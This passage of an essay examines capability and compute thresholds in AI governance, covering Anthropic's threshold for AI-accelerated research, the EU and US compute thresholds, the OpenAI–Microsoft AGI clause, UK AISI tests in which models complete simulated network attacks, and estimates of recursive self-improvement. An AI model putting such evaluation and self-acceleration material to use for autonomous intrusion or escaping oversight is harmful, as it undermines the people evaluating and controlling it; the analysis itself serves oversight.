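The company's risk report that month concluded that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR reviewed that part of the report and didn't think it adequately supported its conclusion (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). By August, Anthropic's best tests of research tasks no longer distinguished between its strongest models. The company still rated the risk "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

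Under version 3.4, one way to meet the threshold is for AI capabilities to improve at double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. If the normal rate is a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling it means an 81-fold improvement, because two years of normal progress (9 × 9) happen in one. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

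Anthropic has had to revise its definition of "double" twice, although the word sounds exact. Readers of version 3.0 could take it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which wouldn't necessarily double progress. Version 3.1 ruled out that reading. Version 3.4 then excluded cases in which AI speeds up research only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz also remarks on the move from simpler to more detailed definitions. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

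The numerical threshold soon had a borderline case. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

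Dismissing the threshold because 1.97 is practically the same as 2 would be an example of the argument of the beard. But 1.97 is an estimate, and AI progress is so complicated to measure that the estimate could easily be off by 0.03. The figure therefore can't show that Anthropic was below the threshold, so what the company should have done depends on how it treats unclear cases.

The wording of version 3.4 helps here because it covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". In a filing on 2 November 2026, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic warned that it might soon reach the threshold (UA.News, *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*). On 10 November, it announced that it had reached the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had contained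 the opposite finding about that model. The two findings are compatible because the announcement was about the company's progress, while the system card was about a single model.

A company that acts on a forecast gives itself a margin. Benchmark results come from research that has already happened, so a company that waits for them may act too late. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, including forecasts for future models. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder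 to check, but argued that publishing the details would help others go faster.

The policy also leaves it unclear whether reaching the threshold by expectation is enough to require an outside review. Anthropic must get one for a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. The company has now met the threshold, but says that Mythos 5.2 hasn't. Zinner reports that Anthropic is still "evaluating the implications".

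On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and move more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company will also wait 14 days before using newly trained AI for research on later models, Mediafax reports in *Anthropic pune frână lansării modelelor avansate de AI*. A standard waiting period has the advantage that nobody has to classify a model first.

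### Common thresholds

Because companies choose their own thresholds, a company with strict ones may lose business to a company with lax ones. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds, which for cyberattacks and biological weapons they would derive from expected harm. For each type of attack, they calculate

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $200 million. If a public AI model increases the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 4%, the total rises to $600 million, so the model is responsible for $400 million. If restricted access reduces this additional harm to a tenth, $40 million remains.

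The method can be used to compare a capability threshold with a harm threshold, but it needs figures that nobody has. The paper assumes values for how attacks divide between kinds of attacker, how much AI improves their chances, and how much each form of restricted access helps. On its central estimates, a company would have to reduce effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release allows to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year, which implies that a public release would cause roughly $67 billion of extra harm a year.

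The calculation also starts from an uncertain estimate of global damage from cybercrime, $500 billion a year with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The target would be about 7.5% at the low end of that range and about 0.75% at the high end.

Anterola and colleagues want to replace their assumptions with data from past incidents, structured estimates from experts, and audits of how well safeguards work. Auditors would need to measure, for example, how often identity checks accept the wrong people and how often attackers evade monitoring. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. For AI research, they use the rate of progress instead of expected harm.

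Their lowest cyber threshold doesn't depend on these uncertain estimates. It applies to a model that can sometimes complete a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish, which no model had done before 2026. They prefer a line between "never" and "sometimes" because a particular success rate, such as 5%, would be easier to dispute. To stop one lucky run from putting a model over the threshold, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero.

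That requirement doesn't stop a single run from deciding the result. With the chosen type of interval, the lower end is zero if the model never succeeds and above zero if it succeeds even once. One success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Requiring a lower end above 1% would mean that a model needed two successes in ten, but then someone would have to justify choosing 1%. Ten failures wouldn't prove much either, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten runs about 60% of the time.

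OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since proposed a different common measure, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. They want companies to agree on capability limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each one. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that it could monitor what its model was doing.

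The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and better models have lower perplexity. An exact limit on perplexity would leave few borderline cases. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without getting closer to the limit.

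## Treating a chosen line as a boundary in nature: compute thresholds

Replacing a vague phrase with an exact number removes most borderline cases, but it makes a different mistake easier. If extra duties apply to every model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, people may start to believe that something changes in a model at that point. Reifying a line means treating a line chosen for convenience as if it marked a difference in kind. It can involve three steps:

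1. People assume that whatever lies just below the line is safe.
2. They assume that whatever lies just above it is different in kind.
3. They stop revising the line, because they think they have found where it belongs.

A teacher who treated a pass mark of 60 as a natural boundary would think that a student who scored 60 understood chemistry and a student who scored 59 didn't. The teacher would also keep the mark at 60 after the exam became much harder.

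This looks like the opposite of the continuum fallacy, but both mistakes can start from the same false premise, that a real difference needs a sharp boundary:

- **Continuum fallacy:** A real difference needs a sharp boundary. There is no sharp boundary between safe and dangerous models. Therefore, they don't really differ.
- **Reifying a line:** A real difference needs a sharp boundary. Safe and dangerous models really differ. Therefore, there is a sharp boundary between them.

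Both arguments are valid, so the fault is in their premises. The series of 1,000 model versions is a counterexample to the premise they share. People who treat a chosen line as a boundary in nature also assume that the boundary is where the legislature put it. Even if epistemicists are right that "dangerous" has a sharp but unknown boundary, it would be a remarkable coincidence if that boundary fell on a power of ten.

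The opposite error to the continuum fallacy is usually called the black-or-white fallacy. One textbook in Walton's survey defines it as failing to admit that there may be middle ground between extremes, and Byerly's textbook describes it as drawing boundaries "too sharply and simply". Byerly gives an example that he thinks commits both fallacies, in which someone insists that people either favour a state that runs everything or don't, and then argues that free medical care leads by degrees to state control of all of life. Walton would call that example a slippery slope.

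Walton's example continues the dispute about abortion. Bruce has drawn his line at the third trimester, and at first he can admit that it is more or less arbitrary and still defend it as clean and precise. In a later version he keeps the same line but declares that it is "the absolute, only right one" and that no hair-splitting will change his mind. Walton suggests that this refusal to answer fair questions might deserve to be called the black-or-white fallacy, although he would prefer another name. Thouless similarly worried that demands for definitions could hinder people by marking off sharply in thought what is "not sharply marked off in fact".

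### What else do the members have in common?

A simple test for a natural kind is whether knowing that something belongs to the group lets us predict properties beyond the measurement that defined it. John Stuart Mill contrasted white things with phosphorus in *A System of Logic* (1843). White things have little in common except being white, whereas chemists keep finding new properties that all phosphorus shares. Chlorine also passes the test, because knowing that atoms have seventeen protons lets us predict that together they will form a greenish gas at room temperature and react with sodium to make salt.

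A compute threshold can seem to pass when it doesn't. Suppose that a model's score on some test of ability depends only on its training compute C:

s = 20 × log₁₀(C / 10^23)

Each tenfold increase in compute then adds 20 points. Suppose also that models are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. Models above 10^25 score 50 on average and models below it score 30, so membership of the upper group predicts a much higher score. But other lines do equally well:

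| Where the line is | Average score below | Average score above | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | 24.8 | 44.8 | 20 |
| 10^25 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 34.8 | 54.8 | 20 |

The difference in averages comes from the slope, and it would be 20 points wherever we drew the line. A better test is whether knowing a model's side of the line helps predict its score once we know exactly how much compute it used. Here it doesn't help. A model trained with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP scores less than 0.2 points more than one trained with 0.99 × 10^25. Some lines, such as the freezing point of water, do pass this stricter test.

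Research on real models gives no reason to expect a special point at 10^25. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that when developers use compute efficiently, a model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the training compute. Ten times as much compute reduces the error by about 11%, and going from 0.99 to 1.01 × 10^25 would reduce it by about 0.1%. This relationship is a power law, which has the same shape at every scale, so no amount of compute stands out. The paper studied much smaller models, though, and a particular ability could still appear suddenly while the average error falls smoothly.

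The test also has to leave out differences that the law itself creates. Models above a legal threshold will all have risk assessments if the law requires developers to write them, just as eighteen-year-olds share the right to vote. If a legislature moved either line, a different group would share the property.

### Europe's 10^25 and America's 10^26

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

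A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters is just under the threshold if trained on 16.6 trillion tokens and just over it if trained on 16.7 trillion, but nobody would expect the extra 0.6% of text to create a new kind of model.

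According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the 10^25 threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. Training a model that large was expected to cost tens of millions of euros, so the threshold also spared most small developers the extra duties. Recital 111 of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and the number as an "initial threshold".

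The lawmakers also included a provision against each of the three steps. One addresses the assumption that everything below the line is safe. It lets the Commission designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can consider factors such as how many users the model has and what tools it can use.

A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can contest this, so the rule doesn't assume that every model above the line is dangerous. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission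 agrees, the extra duties end when the developer hears the decision. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a developer who ignores them while waiting risks breaching them.

The law guards against the line becoming permanent by requiring the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which changes details without passing the whole law again. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

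Some of the Act's wording encourages the first step. The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) repeat the statutory idea that systemic risks are "specific to the most advanced" models, which a reader could take to mean that a less advanced model can't, by definition, pose such a risk. According to the Commission's questions and answers, however, models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks, for example because they reach many people or because of scaffolding, extra software that helps a model do more.

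Officials can set a threshold without treating it as a boundary in nature, as the European Commission does with a second compute threshold. It treats models that can generate text, speech, images or video as "general-purpose" if their training used more than 10^23 FLOP, because that much compute is typical for training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. The Commission adds that this is "not an absolute rule", so a model above 10^23 may be too narrow to count, and one below it may be general enough.

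President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times the European one for systemic risk. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. The order didn't explain the figure, but no model known at the time had used that many operations. It also set a limit of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The thousandfold gap makes sense if officials thought biological data was more dangerous per operation, but it would be hard to explain if either line were a boundary in nature.

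President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its compute threshold remains in state law. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law has no procedure for arguing that a model above the threshold is harmless, or for adding a dangerous one below it, though it requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definition. The missing procedures matter less than they would in Europe because SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish information and report incidents.

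A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have systemic risk under EU law but isn't a frontier model under California law. If both thresholds were attempts to find the same natural boundary, at least one legislature would have made a mistake. But both could be reasonable as lines chosen for convenience, since they attach different duties to the models above them.

### A filter or a verdict

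Two objections to compute thresholds are easy to confuse. One is that the number is arbitrary, since 9 × 10^24 would have done just as well as 10^25. This objection would apply to any exact line, even one on a perfect measure of danger, and the cost example has already answered it. The other objection is that compute predicts danger poorly. That would still apply if 10^25 were the best possible number, and answering it takes evidence about how often compute wrongly predicts whether a model is dangerous.

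In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for using training compute in regulation because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and risks, and because regulators can measure it cheaply and check it from outside. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. But they call compute an imperfect proxy. They want regulators to use it as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and to rely on other evidence when deciding what safeguards a model needs.

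An example shows why that restriction is important. Suppose 20 of 100 models are above the line. Eight of those 20 are dangerous, and so are four of the 80 below the line.

- If regulators test only the models above the line, they can find eight of the 12 dangerous models with a fifth of the tests.
- If they ban every model above the line, they also ban 12 harmless ones.
- If they assume that every model below the line is safe, they miss four dangerous ones.

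The proxy is equally accurate in all three cases. It is useful for deciding which models to examine first, but much worse for reaching a final judgment about them. Someone who treats the line as a boundary in nature starts using it for final judgments without noticing, because the side a model falls on now seems to show what kind of model it is.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She thinks the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Newer small models often outperform older models many times their size, because developers have found better data and training methods. A model can also improve after training, for instance by using more computation on each answer. Hooker suggests adjusting thresholds as the field changes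 and combining them with other measures of risk. Her evidence is a serious problem for relying on a fixed threshold alone, but less of one for Heim and Koessler's filter, since they also want other measures.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California took up the argument that September when he vetoed SB 1047, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. He warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He was predicting that the public would take the first step of reification, and he could be right even if no legislator had made that mistake.

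But Newsom's objection isn't an argument for having no rule. A law that missed small dangerous models would still be better than none because it would cover the large ones, unless the false confidence it created did more harm than good. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold but imposes much lighter duties, so he may have objected less to the number than to the duties attached to it.

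The two sides of the 2024 dispute are closer than they look. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, describe compute as the common initial metric for finding models that need further oversight, and ask for thresholds that are "good, not perfect". They also note that compute has no standard measurement methods, so one developer might count a failed training run that another leaves out. Even when the legal threshold is exact, a model's distance from it may be uncertain, as with the length of a bullfrog's leg bone in the Ontario regulation.

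### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5, a more capable model, that August. In September 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 because it could get more improvement by expanding this second stage on a smaller model than by making the first stage even larger.

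If a legislature had set its compute threshold between these two models, the weaker one would have been above it and the stronger one below. This supports the second objection, that compute is a fallible proxy. It is weaker evidence about the 10^25 threshold, since both models were almost certainly above it. Epoch also expected the reversal to be temporary, because OpenAI would eventually run out of easy gains from the second stage and return to larger training runs. The reversal weakens the claim that more compute always means more ability, but compute could still be a good guide on average.

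A slower and more general problem is that better methods reduce the compute a model needs. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, after two and a half years, a developer could match a model that took 10^25 FLOP with only about 7.4 × 10^23. The interval gives a range of about 1.6 × 10^23 to 2.3 × 10^24. If a threshold of 10^25 FLOP identified some dangerous ability at the start, it would by then miss most of the ways of producing it.

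The ability that 10^25 FLOP produces depends on what researchers know at the time, so a compute threshold goes out of date even if the danger it was meant to track stays the same. This suggests that compute doesn't mark a natural kind, since the number of protons that makes an atom chlorine doesn't fall as chemists improve their equipment.

### Which way to move the line

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the European threshold reflected technology that was two and a half years old, and that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so.

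If officials had taken the third step, we would expect them to revise the threshold slowly, but a slow revision has other explanations. Bertuzzi describes a conflict between adapting to new technology and keeping the law predictable, and a developer planning a long training run has good reason to want the number to stay the same. Officials may also just be busy. An internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Officials wouldn't plan that review if they thought 10^25 was a fact of nature.

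It is also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Suppose that the largest training runs start at 10^25 FLOP and grow fourfold each year. After two and a half years they use 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold meant to single out the most advanced models has to rise by a factor of about 30. If the threshold is instead meant to catch a fixed level of ability, it has to fall over the same period, by a factor of about 13 on the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. The Act lists algorithmic improvements as one reason for revising the threshold, which suggests lowering it, but also calls for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, which suggests raising it.

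The Act supports raising the threshold, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the best models. But a model could then drop out of the category without becoming any safer, only because other companies had built stronger ones. The European Commission mentions that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models, which could justify raising the threshold. If banks have repaired the flaws that last year's best model could exploit, that model is less dangerous than it was. This argument is less convincing for biological weapons, because it is harder to make people immune to a pathogen than to update software.

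Lawmakers would have to decide which of these purposes the line serves before they could calculate a better number. Someone who thought of 10^25 as a boundary in nature, which doesn't need a purpose, would probably not ask what the line is for.

### Staying just under the line

A developer who wants to avoid the extra duties could stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. People respond to other legal thresholds this way. In France, where many employment rules begin at 50 workers, economists have found an unusually large number of firms with 49.

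The European rules block some obvious ways to avoid the compute threshold. The compute total includes what is used to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune the model, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by dividing the work into stages. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a small, efficient variant of a larger model still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger one did.

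An incentive to stop short isn't evidence that any developer has done so. To find out, a researcher could plot how many models fall into each range of training compute and look for a cluster just below 10^25 with a gap just above it. That would be harder than counting French workers, because developers often keep their compute secret, and a researcher can't tell 9.9 × 10^24 from 1.5 × 10^25 using an outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two. GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, but it isn't an example of this behaviour, since Epoch's explanation concerns the best use of compute, not a legal limit.

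The companies with the strongest models also have little to gain from staying under a compute threshold. A company whose rivals train with 10^26 FLOP would have to use less than a tenth of their compute to stay under 10^25, and it would probably rather write the required risk assessments. Staying under the threshold is more tempting for companies that already plan to train models near it.

If researchers did find a cluster of models just below the threshold, someone might mistake the gap above it for a natural boundary, even though the law had produced it. Compute might also become a worse proxy for capability. Developers who stopped at 9.9 × 10^24 operations would have a reason to get as much ability as possible out of that compute, so models just below the line could become more capable than some above it.

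### A contract that depended on AGI

Private companies can also attach large consequences to a line of this kind, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with AGI. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced that October, Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's models until AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until an independent panel of experts verified OpenAI's declaration that AGI had arrived.

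The agreement also used compute as a stand-in. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before the declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. OpenAI described these thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time.

The companies needed the contract to name an event that would end certain payments. A panel's verdict can be such an event even if AI has been improving gradually and AGI is not a natural kind. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had earlier agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. That definition would fail the natural-kind test, because a system doesn't gain a new kind of intelligence when its potential profits pass $100 billion, but it would still be a workable way to decide when investors have earned enough. It would be a mistake to read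 the panel's verdict as a scientific discovery and conclude that a system it had rejected the day before was harmless.

But a line that is hard to locate is a poor basis for large payments. OpenAI had a financial interest in an early declaration of AGI, and Microsoft in a late one. In February 2026 the companies announced that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement, and both published the new terms. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive.

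Neither company's announcement of the new terms mentions AGI, so we can only infer that the old clause is gone. Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes both the February and April statements, also infers this from the phrase about technology progress. The inference seems reasonable for the revenue share, since payments that continue regardless of progress can't end when a panel verifies AGI.

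The end of 2030 is a more arbitrary line than AGI was. It has nothing to do with what AI can do, and nobody will think the technology changes in kind on that date. It is still the better line for two companies that want to know when the payments stop, because both can tell when it has arrived. A government couldn't use a date this way in a safety rule, because a date wouldn't identify which models are dangerous.

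### Applying a line without believing in it

Officials can have good reasons to apply a compute threshold strictly even if they don't believe it marks a boundary in nature. They might refuse to exempt a model trained with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP even though they agree that it is practically the same as one trained with 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers can plan around a threshold that officials apply consistently, and one exemption would make the next one harder to refuse, as when an instructor lowers the pass mark for one student.

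In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), the philosopher John Rawls distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying a particular action that falls under it. An umpire who gives a batter three strikes doesn't have to consider whether four would make a better game, although the people who write the rules of baseball may consider it. In the same way, an official can apply the 10^25 compute threshold to today's models without exceptions while a committee works out whether next year's number should be different.

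It may be hard to keep these roles apart in practice. An official who has spent years sorting models by whether they have "systemic risk" may come to think of them as two kinds of thing, and the name of the legal category encourages this. The Act's procedures for contesting and designating models counter this habit by requiring someone to look at what a particular model can do. But they also bring back some of the discretion that xAI complained about, and a company with good lawyers may contest the presumption more successfully than one with a safe model.

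An official can apply a compute threshold firmly without treating it as a boundary in nature. Suppose testers find that a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP gives serious help to people who want to make a pathogen. An official who applied the threshold firmly would agree that the presumption doesn't cover the model, but would ask the Commission to consider designating it. If the official saw the threshold as a natural boundary, they would instead say that the model can't pose a systemic risk because it is below the threshold.

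## When a gradual change in capability does produce a real threshold

A gradual change in one quantity can cause an abrupt change in another, as in Thouless's example of the overloaded camel, and a rule can then target a real threshold. So although nothing special happens at 10^25 operations, a critic would be wrong to conclude that no line on AI could ever mark a real change in the world.

"Abrupt" is itself vague. The series of 1,000 model versions had a steepest part, but the rise was spread over a few hundred versions, so few people would call it a threshold. A threshold is real if the abrupt change happens at a point that depends on how the world works, and would still happen there if a legislature moved its line. AI could have such thresholds for at least two reasons. Some tasks fail if any one step fails, and AI can help people build better AI.

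### Thirty-two steps

Suppose that a task has n steps, that a model completes each step with probability p however it did on the others, and that a single failure ruins the whole task. The model's chance of completing the task is then pⁿ. With 32 steps, it rises like this:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in 4 billion |
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
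| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 73% |

Going from 50% to 80% on each step is a big improvement, but the model still almost always fails at the whole task. Going from 98% to 99% on each step raises its success rate on the whole task by about 20 percentage points. A tester who recorded only completed tasks would see no progress for a long time and then a lot.

The chance of completing the task rises steeply, but not all at once. If each new model halved the failure rate per step, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, that chance would go from 3% to 19%, 44% and 67%. A tester who measured the individual steps would have some warning of the rise.

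The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that it estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its ten attempts, while Opus 4.6 finished it in none of its ten. So an average gain of six steps separated a model that never took over the simulated network from one that sometimes did.

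A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer version may well be better than GPT-5.5, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be luck.

If the steps were independent and each attempt ended at the first failure, as the simple calculation assumes, an average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 would imply about 97.6%. Those rates would give Opus 4.6 a 22% chance of finishing and the first version of Mythos Preview a 46% chance. Both models finished less often than that, but ten attempts each are too few to show that the calculation is wrong.

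Another reason to think it is wrong is that real steps are not independent. One step may be so hard that a model fails there every time, however reliable it is elsewhere. In AISI's other simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office computing part, so we learned little about its skill with industrial equipment. A single hard step can make the threshold sharper than the table suggests, because a model that learns to do it may go from never finishing to finishing often.

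But a model that can notice a mistake and try again doesn't fail the whole task because of one error. AISI let the models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven earlier models and finds that each tenfold increase in the computation they use during an attack improves performance by about the same amount. The point at which a model starts to succeed therefore depends partly on how much its user is willing to spend.

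### When improvements feed on themselves

Suppose that one round of research with AI's help improves AI by one unit, and that each later round yields r times as much as the round before. If r is below 1, the total improvement is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99. When r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Epidemics have the same threshold, since an outbreak dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. The threshold follows from the mathematics and is not a convention that a legislature could change. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that no level of capability will suddenly transform the world, but they made an exception for this kind of feedback.

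In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues try to estimate how strong the feedback in AI research is. They ask how much the rate of new improvements changes when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Higher efficiency means that developers need less training compute to reach a given ability. If the rate rises by less than 1%, growth gradually slows, although AI keeps getting better in this model. If it rises by more than 1%, progress speeds up even if developers add no more researchers or chips, which the paper calls "self-sustaining acceleration".

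They estimate the strength of the feedback by multiplying three numbers:

- **The return to research.** This is about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.
- **The effect of better AI on research effort.** There is almost no direct evidence about this.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

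The product is greater than 1 if the unknown number is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means the feedback sustains itself if one extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at around 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when their effect on productivity was close to nothing. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

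The 9% could be too high, because the engineers were judging their own productivity and, according to the paper, fourfold is very likely an overestimate. It could also be too low, because it is an average over the whole period and the most recent point may have been worth much more than the first. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making better research decisions than Anthropic's human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but this is weaker evidence because it shows how much OpenAI expects AI to help, not how much it does.

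The main evidence on the other side is about bottlenecks. A million AI researchers would be of limited use if they all had to wait for the same chips to run their experiments. The easiest improvements may also run out, or progress may depend on data that AI can't supply. AI may speed up only part of the work. If half of the compute needed to train a model goes to a process that AI can't improve, then AI can at most halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which the feedback may be above 1 for a while and then fall below it.

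*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that this sort of friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers who wrote the economics paper are less confident. They don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also call their calibration "very loose".

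Even if r goes above 1, how fast capability grows depends on how long each round takes. At r = 1.1, the gain per round doubles after about seven rounds, which is seven weeks if a round takes a week and three and a half years if it takes six months. AI research could therefore pass a real threshold without anyone noticing much difference for a year or two. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential without capability heading towards infinity by a fixed date, which would require the time per round to shrink rapidly towards zero.

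Self-sustaining acceleration is also a much higher threshold than a doubling in the rate of progress, which is roughly what Anthropic said in November it had reached. In the simple sum, an r of only 0.5 is enough for the feedback to double the improvement from the first round.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers have also argued about whether abilities jump as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until their training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then their scores rose sharply. On a test of understanding words in context, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected a flaw in its design. PaLM, which had a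 similar design but several times as much training compute, later did better than guessing.

Even this evidence wouldn't support a fixed compute threshold, since Wei and colleagues stressed that better training data could lower the scale at which an ability appears.

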